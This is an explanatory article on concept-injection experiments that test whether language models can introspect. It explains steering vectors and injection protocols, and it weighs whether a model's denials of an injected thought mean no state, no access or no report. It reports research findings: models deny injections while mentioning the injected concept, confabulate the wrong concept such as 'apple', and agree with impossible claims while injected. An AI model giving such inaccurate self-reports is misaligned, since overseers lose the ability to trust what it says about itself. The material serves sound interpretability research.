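# Null results in language-model introspection experiments: the "nothing to report" and "bad prompt" objections

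## What it means when a model denies an injected thought

Concept injection tests whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can report on its own internal state. An experimenter picks a concept, such as bread, and finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with it. The experimenter then adds that pattern to the model's activity while the model reads and answers a question about whether anything has been added. Because the experimenter knows what was added, they can check the model's answer, which they can't do with ordinary questions about a model's "thoughts".

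The model usually answers that it detects nothing, which is a denial if the experimenter has injected a thought. The obvious interpretation is that the model has no access to its own internal state. This may be right, but there are two objections. The "nothing to report" objection is that the injection left no state of the kind the question asks about, so "no" was a fair answer. The "bad prompt" objection is that the state was present and the model could access it, but the question failed to elicit a report.

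### Tokens, layers and steering vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers, a few dozen in many models. Each layer computes a result from that vector and the vectors at earlier tokens, then adds the result to the vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the newest position into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

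A model's activations are the values in its residual stream at a given moment. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. An experimenter can estimate such a direction by running the model on two texts that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For example, subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for the same prompt in capital letters gives a vector for "all caps". This difference is called a steering vector. The experimenter multiplies it by a factor, called the injection strength, before adding it to the residual stream.

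Adding a steering vector usually makes a model talk about the concept the vector represents. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, describes an earlier demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, in which a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge incessantly. The model showed no sign of noticing this until it had already mentioned the bridge many times, when anyone reading its output could have noticed too. An introspection experiment has to show awareness that the model could not have gained by reading its own output.

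### Lindsey's experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) set the pattern that later experiments follow or modify. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first published the work online in October 2025. He tested nine Claude models then in production, the newest being Claude Opus 4.1.

The vectors come first. Lindsey drew a random list of 50 words, among them dust, trumpets, poetry, oceans and bread. For each word he gave the model the request "Tell me about {word}." and recorded the activations on the last token before the model's answer, the point at which the model is about to talk about the thing. He did the same for 100 other words, averaged those recordings, and subtracted the average:

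*v*(bread) = *h*(bread) − mean of *h* over the 100 baseline words

Here *h* stands for the activations at one chosen layer. The subtraction removes what requests about different words have in common, such as the readiness to explain something, and leaves what is specific to bread, though imperfectly. Lindsey warns that his vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one.

A short scripted conversation follows. The user introduces himself as an interpretability researcher and explains that he can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, which he will do on half the trials, leaving the other half as controls. The script supplies the model's reply, "Ok." The user then announces trial 1 and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Other researchers have reused this script. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) varies the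 trial number to collect many answers but otherwise uses the script almost word for word, so any quirk in the wording carries over to its results.

The injection begins at the line break before the announcement of the trial. From there on, at every token, Lindsey adds the vector to the residual stream at the chosen layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *v*

where *α* is the injection strength. He keeps adding it through the question and through every token of the model's answer. The model therefore processes the explanation undisturbed, and the question and its own reply under injection. He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

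A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the answer met all four of these criteria:

- It says yes, there is an injected thought.
- It names the right concept, or one close to it.
- It claims the detection before the concept's name appears in the text.
- It is coherent, with no garbled passages or hallucinations.

The third criterion deals with the Golden Gate problem. Once a model has written "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, it can infer from its own words that something is wrong.

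At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and at strength 2, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. That is about ten successes in 50 trials at the best of many settings tried, so the underlying rate could well be somewhat lower. The successes are impressive because none of the production models claimed to detect anything on 100 control trials, which used the same prompt with no injection. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply make the model more likely to say "yes". He injected them while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in affirmative answers.

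Opus 4.1 did not necessarily deny the injection on the other 80% of trials, so any argument from denials needs a separate count of them. The grader also fails a "yes" that names the wrong concept, an answer that opens with the concept's name, and an answer that drifts into nonsense. It fails the reply "I do not have thoughts or mental states, so I cannot detect injected thoughts", which is closer to a refusal to do the task than a report about the trial. A model can also succeed at detection (saying that something was injected) but fail at identification (naming it). Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models and found that these can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably say what it is. Lindsey's score counts every such answer as a failure. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which builds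 its vectors by Lindsey's method, reports detection separately because a fall in the joint score does not show which component failed.

### What would count as introspection

Lindsey says that a model demonstrates introspective awareness when it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four conditions.

- Accuracy: the description is true of the state.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its training data told it so is accurate and ungrounded.
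- Internality: the causal path runs inside the model and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has registered the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. A state that merely pushes a word out of the model does not qualify.

Lindsey illustrates the fourth condition with an example. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating whatever makes it say "love". It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then, because of the stimulation, finish with "love". The report is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not recognise the state before finishing the sentence. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether there is an injected thought at all, since a push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". He concedes that the evidence for the fourth condition is indirect, because he did not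 find the metacognitive representation itself.

Other researchers define introspection differently. Comsa and Shanahan, whom Lindsey discusses, require an accurate description and a causal process linking it to the state. A model that works out its state by rereading its own transcript would meet that definition. Song and colleagues object that this leaves out privileged access, and they require a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same or fewer resources. The first three of Lindsey's conditions matter most for interpreting denials. Together they describe introspective access, which is the ability to report an internal state accurately because of that state, without relying on the model's own written output.

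Lindsey's definition sets conditions for when a response *demonstrates* introspective awareness. In a footnote, he writes that a model could in principle introspect without any of it appearing in its answers, much as people who can neither speak nor write presumably still introspect. He studies only introspection expressed in words. By his standard, a denial on an injected trial therefore fails to demonstrate introspection, but it doesn't show that none took place.

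A single denial is also not a null result, because a null result describes a whole experiment. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of "yes" answers on injected trials, and the false-positive rate, *F*, is the share on control trials. An experiment gives a null result when *H* is no higher than *F*, allowing for chance. Opus 4.1 failed on many injected trials in Lindsey's experiment, but the result was not null, because *F* was zero and *H* was above it. A model that always says "yes" gives a null result, because *H* and *F* are both 100%. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result from more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Ferrara altered the models' internal computation and asked them whether something had changed. No model's answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones better than guessing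 would.

### The two objections in Lindsey's list of failures

Lindsey sorts the common failures into five kinds, and both objections already appear in his remarks on them.

The simplest failure is a flat denial, which typically occurs when the injection is weak. Lindsey allows that these injections could be "below threshold", meaning too weak for the model to plausibly notice. This is the most basic form of the "nothing to report" objection. It can be stated as a falsifiable claim that the injection produced no state of the kind the question asks about on this trial, so the denial is not a failure of introspection. Lindsey responds that the model fails to detect some concepts at strengths sufficient for detecting others, which suggests to him a more genuine failure.

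That answer is weaker than it looks, because strength is a multiplier applied to each concept's own vector, and the same multiplier may affect the model differently for "dust" than for "justice". "Threshold" is also ambiguous. A vector below the threshold might be so weak that later layers erase its effect, leaving no state to report. Or it might leave a faint state that some instrument could detect but the model's own processing cannot, in which case the model lacks access to something real. Only the first possibility supports the objection.

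In the second kind of failure, the model denies the injection but mentions the injected concept. With the vector for "ocean" added, Opus 4.1 replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey calls such cases clear failures of introspective awareness, but adds in a parenthesis that they may only be failures to *demonstrate* it, because something else, such as a refusal impulse, may be masking introspective mechanisms that are at work.

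The "bad prompt" objection is that the state was present and the model had access to it, but this question, worded this way and put to a model with these habits, did not elicit a report. An impulse to refuse comes more from training than from wording, but the wording triggers it, and a different question might not. Lindsey provides some support for this objection. He used one prompt template or a handful for each experiment and says the results probably depend on the choice. He also found that some older Claude models tended to decline introspective exercises, while versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

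The ocean reply is the best single case for showing the limits of each objection. It rules out the idea that the injection did nothing, since an answer to that question would not otherwise mention an ocean. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version of the "nothing to report" objection, which holds that the vector made certain words more likely, whereas the question asked about a thought. Lindsey kept adding the vector at every token of the reply, so the ocean in the second sentence shows that the vector was affecting word choice by then, but not that a reportable state was in place when the model wrote "I don't". The reply also doesn't show whether the model lacked access to the state or had access and failed to report it.

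The remaining failures matter less for interpreting denials, though they affect the counts. At high strengths the concept dominates the response, which may become nonsense. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". When the concept is injected in later layers, the model sometimes denies an injected thought and then reverses itself mid-answer. With "amphitheaters" injected, Opus 4.1 denied any injected thought, called its mental state "my typical amphitheaters", stopped at the odd phrase and changed its answer to yes. This fails the internality condition because the model could have learned of the injection from its own sentence. Some models also claim injected thoughts on control trials, though Opus 4.1 never did.

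Either objection can be used to explain away any null result, because someone can always imagine a better prompt or insist that whatever the injection left behind was not really a "thought". The objections deserve weight when they come with a prediction. If the prompt is to blame, some other prompt should raise the hit rate without changing the false-positive rate. If the injection left no thought to report, measurements inside the model should also fail to find one.

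### No state, no access, no report

A denial can thus mean three different things.

| The denial means | Is a state of the kind asked about present? | Does the model have access to it? | What the "no" amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state | No | The question does not arise | A correct answer |
| No access | Yes | No | A failure of introspection |
| No report | Yes | Yes | A failure to elicit what the model could have reported |

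Only the middle row supports the conclusion people usually draw from a denial. A denial belongs in the top row under the "nothing to report" objection and in the bottom row under the "bad prompt" objection, so the two objections can't both be right about the same trial. They could both be partly right across an experiment if weak injections leave no state to report and the model denies strong ones because it habitually says no.

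The top row is the easiest to test. Ferrara notes that a null result can be dismissed on the grounds that "there is nothing to report", and answers this objection by looking inside the model. A later study, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), added a direction associated with pain to three open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the three, named pain in none of the 2,880 trials with a vector added. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell pain from sadness at the last token before the answer with 98% to 100% accuracy. The injection had therefore not faded before the model answered, though this doesn't explain why the model failed to name pain.

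The same evidence supports much weaker conclusions about the other two rows. A probe reads the model's state from outside, and Ferrara notes that its success does not show that the model uses the information. After he added a small set of trained weights to the models, the two smaller models reported the state correctly on every task held out from training. So a model's answers can carry the information, but the training may have created the connection between the state and the answer. This is suggested by the finding that, with weights trained to report six directions, a model named almost none of five new ones under the wording used in training.

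Evidence for the bottom row would show that the model had detected the injection internally and was beginning to form a report of it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to this. It describes an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, that denies injections in its written answers, so a tester who read only those answers would have recorded a lack of access. But the scores the model gives to possible next words show signs of detection, which are clearer in the intermediate layers and fade towards the last.

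### The order of checks

It makes sense to check first whether the state is present, because rewording the question cannot elicit a report of a state that is absent.

1. Check that the injection left something in the model, and that it was still there where the answer forms.
2. Ask whether that something is what the question names. A pull towards the word "ocean" may or may not be an injected thought about the ocean.
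3. Vary the wording of the question, keeping the injection the same, and see whether the denials go away.
4. Measure detection without relying on the spoken answer, for instance from the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no" before it picks one.
5. Find out whether training has taught the model to deny having thoughts whatever its internal state.
6. If a new prompt produces more detections, run control trials with that same prompt. An improvement in the hit rate counts for little if false positives rise with it.
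7. If the result is still null, work out how large an ability the experiment could have missed with the number of trials it ran.

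## Checking that the injection left something in the model

The causal version of the "nothing to report" objection is that the added vector had no remaining effect at the point where the model forms its answer. Whether an effect that did remain counts as a "thought" is a separate question.

An injection can leave nothing usable in the model for four reasons. The vector may be too weak. The experimenter may add it at a layer or token from which it can't affect the answer. Later layers may cancel it. Or it may be so strong that the model stops writing sensible text. Each possibility needs its own check, at the same strength, layer and concept that produced the model's denial, because results vary widely with all three.

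### Too weak

The same strength can mean very different things in different experiments. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar and colleagues use strength 4 on vectors with an average length of about 4,700, so they add roughly 19,000 units to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first shrink every vector to length 1, so their strength 5 adds 5 units to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Neither figure shows how large the addition is next to what was already there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) builds that comparison into the formula:

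*h*′ = *h* + *α* · *r* · *v*

Here *v* has length 1 and *r* is the typical length of the residual stream activations at the chosen layer. A strength of 0.1 therefore adds a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation.

An experimenter can check that an injection affected the model by raising the injection strength in steps and measuring something other than the introspective report. Lindsey's unrelated yes-or-no questions provide such a measure, because the answers mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose. An injection passes if the concept visibly affects what the model writes while the text stays coherent. If the model still denies the injection at that strength, a weak injection does not explain the denial. On the introspection question, Lindsey found that strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well, though the best strength varied by concept.

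The length of an injected vector doesn't show on its own whether the injection was strong enough, because vectors of equal length can have very different effects. Lindsey also injected random vectors, and Opus 4.1 detected none of them until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length in his main experiment. At that length it detected only 9 of 100. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. Random vectors probably have less effect because a random direction misses most of what later layers respond to.

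Real concepts also differ in how often the model detects them. Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, always at strength 4, and ran 100 trials on each. The average detection rate was 38%, but the model never detected 63 of the concepts and detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time. It detected "garlic" on every trial and "silk" on none. The researchers divided the concepts into 242 with a detection rate of 32% or more and 258 with a lower rate. They chose 32% because a simple classifier, given only the vectors, separated the two groups best at that cut-off. The cut-off is convenient for analysis, but the model still sometimes detects concepts just below it.

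Macar and colleagues found little sign that the undetected concepts had weaker vectors. The correlation between a vector's length and its detection rate was −0.15, so longer vectors were detected very slightly less often. The replies suggest that only some of the undetected concepts influenced what the model wrote. The model denied having an injected thought both when "silk" was injected and when "irony" was. It wrote nothing related to silk in the first reply, but in the second it compared itself to "a character in a philosophical joke". That comparison looks like an effect of the vector, though a model might make it anyway in such a strange experiment. A better test would give the denials to a judge who doesn't know which concept was injected, and see whether the judge can guess it more often than chance.

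Another check is to write the start of the model's answer for it, a technique called prefilling. Macar and colleagues supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model continue. On a random sample of 100 concepts, it named the right one about 58% of the time. When it answered freely, its detection rate was about 40%. The vector evidently affected the model's choice of words more often than the model reported an injection. Since the vector was still being added as the model answered, it could have pushed the model directly towards the right word, but even that would show that the injection had an effect.

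The researchers also found that injecting "monuments", a concept with a detection rate of 0%, had an effect inside Gemma3-27B. The model has features that promote the answer "No", and an injection can suppress them through other features in earlier layers. When the researchers reset those earlier features to their values without an injection, the strongest "No" feature became more active. The injection had therefore been suppressing it, but less than injections of detected concepts do. This suggests that in some denials the injection does leave a signal, but one too weak to change the answer.

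### Wrong layer or wrong token

A vector added at one token affects all the higher layers at that token. It reaches later tokens only when those layers use attention to draw information from earlier positions. So if an experimenter injects a vector into an earlier sentence after the last layer, no layer remains to carry the change to the answer, and the model would be right to report nothing, however good its introspection.

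Lindsey avoids this problem by adding the vector throughout the answer, but his results peaked at one layer and declined at earlier and later layers. He computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so a poor result at a given layer may mean that the layer represents the concept poorly or that it is a poor place to intervene. Varying the two layers separately would help distinguish these explanations.

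Lederman and Mahowald found an even wider range in Qwen3-235B, a large open model, where detection averaged over strengths ran from 54% for injections at layer 30 to under 4% at layer 80. Smaller shifts in layer can also matter. *Did I See It or Think It?* tests Gemma-3-27B on images as well as injected concepts, and one of its prompts produced no "yes" answers with injections at layer 37. With the same prompt and strength, injections at layer 33 produced "yes" on 25% of 150 concepts. An experimenter who had tried only layer 37 would have recorded a failure. The 25% would still need to be compared with control trials, because under another prompt in the same experiment the model claimed injected thoughts for 93% of concept images with no injection.

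An experimenter can check whether an injection at particular tokens can affect the answer by asking the model where the injection happened. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which it was. They repeated this for each of the other nine sentences without changing the text, so neither the wording nor a preference for a particular number could produce a high score. The model scored 88% with injections at layer 2 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8, but fell to chance (10%) beyond layer 8.

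The model passes if it scores above chance at the layer and tokens used in the detection question. In this version, though, the prompt told the model that one sentence had an injected thought, so the model could not deny that there was one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a design that allows denials. The experimenter injects at one of ten labelled tokens, and the model may answer with a label or "none". Each injected run has a matching run with identical text and no injection.

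### Overwritten before the answer

An injection can also take effect and then fade, which is how Hahami and colleagues explain the collapse beyond the early layers. In their account, the attention components respond to an injection at any layer, but later computation pulls the residual stream back towards its normal course. Only early injections leave enough layers for the model to use the signal before that happens.

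So a failure with a late injection doesn't necessarily mean that the injection vanished. Hahami and colleagues also asked the model a yes-or-no question about injected thoughts and compared its scores for the two answers. Averaged over strengths, injections at layer 30 lowered the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by about 0.4. The injections had almost the same effect on factual questions unrelated to introspection. They therefore affected the model's output but didn't make it better at answering the question about injected thoughts.

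Experimenters can check whether an injection has faded by measuring at the last token before the answer. A measurement where the vector was added would always detect it, even if it faded later. An injection passes if injected trials can still be distinguished from control trials at that last token.

An experimenter can also stop injecting before the answer starts. When Lederman and Mahowald did this in Qwen3-235B, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or above. Whatever supports detection therefore remained after the injection ended, while naming the concept depended much more on continuing to add the vector.

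### So strong that the text breaks down

Strong injections can produce garbled or off-topic answers, which Lindsey calls "brain damage". Mistaking these answers for denials would make introspection look worse than it is.

The check is to grade coherence separately and report how many answers pass. Lederman and Mahowald sort answers into coherent ones, general denials of having mental states, garbled text, off-topic replies and hallucinations, and calculate detection rates from the first two groups only. They require at least 5% of answers to be coherent at every layer, which is a low threshold. At the layers with the fewest coherent answers, the remaining answers could come from the few trials on which the vector had the least effect, which would make their detection rate too low.

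An injection passes if most answers stay coherent and the model can still answer ordinary questions while the injection is in place. Injections into Opus 4.1 met this standard at strength 2, where the model gave no incoherent answers to Lindsey's unrelated questions. For some concepts, there may be no strength at which the injection has a measurable effect and the answers stay coherent. If the model denies noticing such a concept, the denial is not evidence for or against introspective access.

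### Injecting first and asking afterwards

Keeping the vector in place during the question creates another difficulty, because an effect on the answer may last only as long as the injection continues. *Latent Introspection*, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, removes the vector before asking the question. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers.

The protocol relies on the way transformers store earlier text. As a model processes each token, it saves some of the results from every layer in a store called the key-value cache, and attention at later tokens reads from it. The experiment has four steps:

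1. Add the concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processes a first user message and a fixed reply.
2. Remove the vector, keeping the cache that the model built under its influence.
3. Add a second user message, without any injection, that asks about the first turn.
4. Start the answer with "The answer is" and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

The model writes nothing while the vector is active, so it can't discover the injection by rereading strange output of its own. The text is also identical with and without the injection, so any difference in the probabilities must come from what the injection left in the cache.

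Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Across 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. The exception was one prompt where noise raised it by 10.9 points and concept vectors by 45.1. As in Lindsey's experiment, a disturbance of the same size was mostly not enough to produce the effect.

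### Reading out the injected concept

A change in the probability of "yes" doesn't show what the injection left in the model, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether they could identify the injected concept. The nine concepts were cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music.

After the injection, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for a number. They took the activations at layer 62, applied the model's final scoring step to them early, and turned the scores for the digits into probabilities. They used these probabilities as the readout instead of the number the model would have written. They discarded the "no injection" option, so the readout always favoured some concept, even if the model would have denied any injection. They also shuffled the list and averaged over five orders, so the model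 could not do well just by preferring a particular digit.

They summarise the result as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much the readout tells an observer about which concept went in:

*I* = Σ *p*(*i*, *j*) · log₂ [ *p*(*i*, *j*) / ( *p*(*i*) · *p*(*j*) ) ]

The sum covers every pair of an injected concept *i* and a readout *j*. *p*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of that pair, and *p*(*i*) and *p*(*j*) are the probabilities of *i* and *j* separately. If the readout is independent of the injection, *p*(*i*, *j*) equals *p*(*i*) · *p*(*j*), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero.

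Take a small made-up example with two concepts, music and fear, injected equally often. Suppose the readout is right three times in four, whichever concept went in. Each of the two correct pairs then has probability 3/8, each of the two wrong pairs has probability 1/8, and every single probability is 1/2:

*I* = 2 · (3/8) · log₂(1.5) + 2 · (1/8) · log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits

A perfect readout would give 1 bit, so 75% accuracy provides less information than the percentage suggests. A readout that always gave "fear" for music and "music" for fear would also provide 1 bit, because an observer could work out the concept every time. So mutual information measures how well an observer can identify the concept from the readout, whether or not the labels are right.

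With nine equally likely concepts, the readout could carry at most log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of information about which one was injected. It carried 0.61 bits when the prompt described the injection accurately and added no background. Adding a document that explains how a model could introspect raised this to 1.05 bits, about as much as reliably identifying which of two roughly equal groups the concept belonged to. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, which probably overstates the method's performance slightly because that prompt was selected for its score. Under that prompt, the readout identified programming almost every time, death 89% of the time and truth 86% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread.

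Under the prompt that gave 1.05 bits, the readout is uneven across concepts. The third column gives a label's average share over all nine injections, and the last column is the second divided by the third.

| Injected concept | Probability of the correct label | Average probability of that label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 2.3 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 3.0 |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 8.1 |
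| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 6.6 |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.1 |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 0.6 |

The labels "programming" and "truth" together receive three quarters of the probability on average, whichever concept the experimenter injects, so their high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. "Love" has a much lower score but the highest ratio, because it rarely gains much probability unless the experimenter injects that concept.

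Death is the most useful case for judging a failed readout because it scored 6% under this prompt and 89% under the best one, with the same vectors, layers and strength. Its low score doesn't show that the injection left nothing in the model. The same may be true of cats. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the cat vector while the model was writing, the model started talking about cats unprompted, so the vector does represent something about cats. The injection's trace may have faded from the cache or survived in a form that this question didn't detect.

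### Persistence without recognition

Lederman and Mahowald accept that these readouts show that the effects of an injection persist. They reply that persistence doesn't make the information available to whatever mechanism the model uses for introspection, so the model may not recognise the effects.

The injection could leave a bias towards programming in the cache. When the model later reads the list, the line containing "programming" may match that bias and attract more attention, which would raise the score of the number beside it. Nothing in this process would represent the fact that someone had injected a thought. The shuffled list rules out a simple urge to say "programming", because the answer is a digit, but it doesn't rule out this kind of bias.

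Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they find that prompts with better concept readouts also tend to have better detection, with a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that both depend on the same ability. But the correlation was weak and not statistically significant in the two larger models they tested. They also note that mutual information "is highest where detection is at chance", so the best readout came from a prompt under which the model could not tell injected trials from controls.

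### What would rule the objection out

Lederman and Mahowald's reply limits what a readout can show about introspection, but a readout can still refute the causal form of the objection, which is that the injection left nothing in the model. Finding a persistent trace refutes that claim even if the model never recognised the trace. In that case, either the model failed to access the trace or the experiment failed to elicit a report of it.

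To rule the objection out for a particular set of denials, an experimenter would need to show all of the following:

- The model's answers were coherent at the strength used.
- A trace of the injection was present at the last token before the answer, after the injection had stopped.
- The trace identified the concept better than chance, on trials that played no part in building the readout.
- These results held for the same model, layer and concept that produced the denials.

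A difference in activations immediately after the injection would not be enough to show that the injection left something in the model, because adding any vector creates one. Success with another concept would not be enough either, since a clear trace of "programming" doesn't show that "bread" left one. An effect on the model's words while the vector is still active, such as the "ocean" reply, refutes the bluntest version of the objection, that the injection did nothing at all. It doesn't show that any effect would last after the injection stops.

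Failing these checks doesn't prove the "nothing to report" objection right, because a different prompt or a more sensitive probe might find a trace that the first one missed. The case that the state was absent is strongest when the injection cannot affect the answer, as when the experimenter adds the vector to earlier tokens after the last layer.

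## Whether the injected state is what the question asks about

A lasting trace does not refute the conceptual version of the "nothing to report" objection. On that version, something is present, but it is not an injected thought, or the model does not have it in a form it could report. Similarly, someone whose blood sugar has risen can truthfully say that no new idea has entered their head, even though a blood test would detect the change.

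### What counts as an injected thought

The argument is that if injecting a vector for "ocean" only makes the model more likely to say "ocean", the model has no thought about the ocean, so its "no" is true.

Lindsey's script partly settles this, because the researcher in it defines "thought". He tells the model that he has found "patterns in your neural activity that correspond to concepts" and can inject these patterns, which he calls "thoughts". Under that definition, the vector for "ocean" is an injected thought if it corresponds to the model's concept of the ocean, whether or not language models think. An experimenter can test this by checking whether injecting the vector makes the model talk about oceans. A random vector would fail the test, so a model that denies an injected thought after a random injection is right. If the model ignores the definition and takes "thought" in some richer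 sense, the wording has misled it, and the "bad prompt" objection applies.

Anyone who raises the objection also has to accept that some injections produce thoughts and others don't. Opus 4.1 sometimes said yes and named the right concept, and it never claimed a detection on control trials. If steering vectors were never thoughts, those yes answers would all be false, even though they named the concept Lindsey had injected.

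The "nothing to report" objection can't easily claim that a thought was present on one trial and absent on another when both used the same concept. If the concept, layer, strength and prompt are the same, so is the model's state before it answers, and the answers differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose the model says "yes" on 60 trials out of 100 and "no" on 40. If the 60 were true reports of a thought, the thought was also there on the other 40. Most concepts gave mixed results in Macar and colleagues' experiments, where Gemma3-27B detected at least 382 of the 500 concepts on some trials but not on others.

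The objection could still apply to concepts the model never detects, such as "silk", if their vectors lack something that the others have. It could also apply if the "yes" answers are reports of something vaguer than a thought.

### Detecting a change without its content

Lederman and Mahowald provide the best evidence that the answers are about something vaguer. They put Lindsey's question to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, following his procedure to build and inject vectors for his 50 concepts and 771 other common nouns. They tested each concept at every combination of 15 layers and five strengths in Qwen (61,575 trials) and eight layers and four strengths in Llama (26,272 trials). Claude 3 Haiku graded whether each answer claimed a detection and whether it named the right concept.

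Both models detected injections far more often than they identified them. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen's detection rate peaked at 54%, but its correct identification rate never exceeded 14%. Llama's detection and identification rates both peaked at layer 30, at 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false positives in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 10%, so Qwen's detection rate of under 4% at layer 80 is not good evidence of detection.

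When the models named the wrong concept, they often guessed common words. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale of human ratings) and more pleasant. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic. On their account, the model registers that something unusual has happened without reliable access to what it was, and then makes up the content. They argue that if the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses would be related to the injected concept.

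Their grading weakens that last argument. They told the grader to accept any guess related in meaning to the injected concept, such as "weather" for "lightning", and to mark a guess as wrong only if it had no connection with the concept. The wrong guesses were therefore unrelated by definition. This leniency also strengthens the main result, because identification stayed at or below 14% even with near misses counted as correct.

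It is also unclear why the models say "apple". Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, which suggests that it is a default answer, but Llama gives it 0.01% and still guesses it more often than anything else. The injections themselves may push Qwen towards fruit. Qwen normally answers no to "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", but it said yes on 23% of injected trials, and none of the ten concepts injected in that test was a fruit.

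In a priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok." with the concept, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. On control trials, neither model took the stray word as a sign of an injected thought. On injected trials, the word helped more with naming the concept than with detecting the injection:

| Model | Largest gain in detection | Largest gain in identification |
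|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 11.4 points (22.7% to 34.1%, layer 75) | 17.7 points (6.1% to 23.8%, layer 35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.8 points (28.7% to 36.5%, layer 40) | 9.3 points (8.1% to 17.4%, layer 40) |

The difference is small for Llama. For Qwen, the rates without priming don't match those in the main experiment, so these figures are best compared only with each other. They suggest that once a model has said yes, it takes the content of its answer from whatever is available, including a word in its context.

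The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. In Qwen's answers, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names appeared after about 15 words with injections at layer 20, and after about 43 words with injections at layer 35. The vector stayed in place throughout the answer, so it had time to push the model towards the right word. Macar and colleagues likewise find largely separate circuits for detection and identification in Gemma3-27B.

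A "yes" may not be about the model's own state. Lederman and Mahowald showed an injected model a transcript of another model in the experiment and asked whether that other model had received a thought. The injected model had no evidence either way, yet with injections at many layers it said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. At those layers, the injection seems to make the model agree that a thought was injected, whichever model the question is about.

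With injections in Qwen's early layers, the model claimed detections much more often under the first-person prompt than under the third-person one. An earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence that the model has direct access to its own state rather than merely inferring it. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The third-person prompt was much longer than the first-person one, and when they wrote a first-person prompt of similar length, detections in the early layers fell to about the third-person level. They also tried a short third-person prompt that asked Qwen about thoughts injected into a separate character called Chat. This prompt produced many more "yes" answers than the long third-person one, though often still fewer than the first-person question.

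Injected Qwen also agreed with claims that could not be true. On 29% of trials with injections at layer 30 and strength 6, it said it could feel hands, and on 16% it said Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims at the same layer, so some of its detections probably depend on its own state. But it may detect little more than that something is unusual.

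Under the script's definition, a vague "yes" is still true and a "no" is still false, because the researcher did inject a pattern that corresponds to a concept. But the "no" reveals a different failure. The model may have been able to tell that something had changed without having access to any thought about bread, so it could reasonably say no when asked about a thought.

### What the compound question loses

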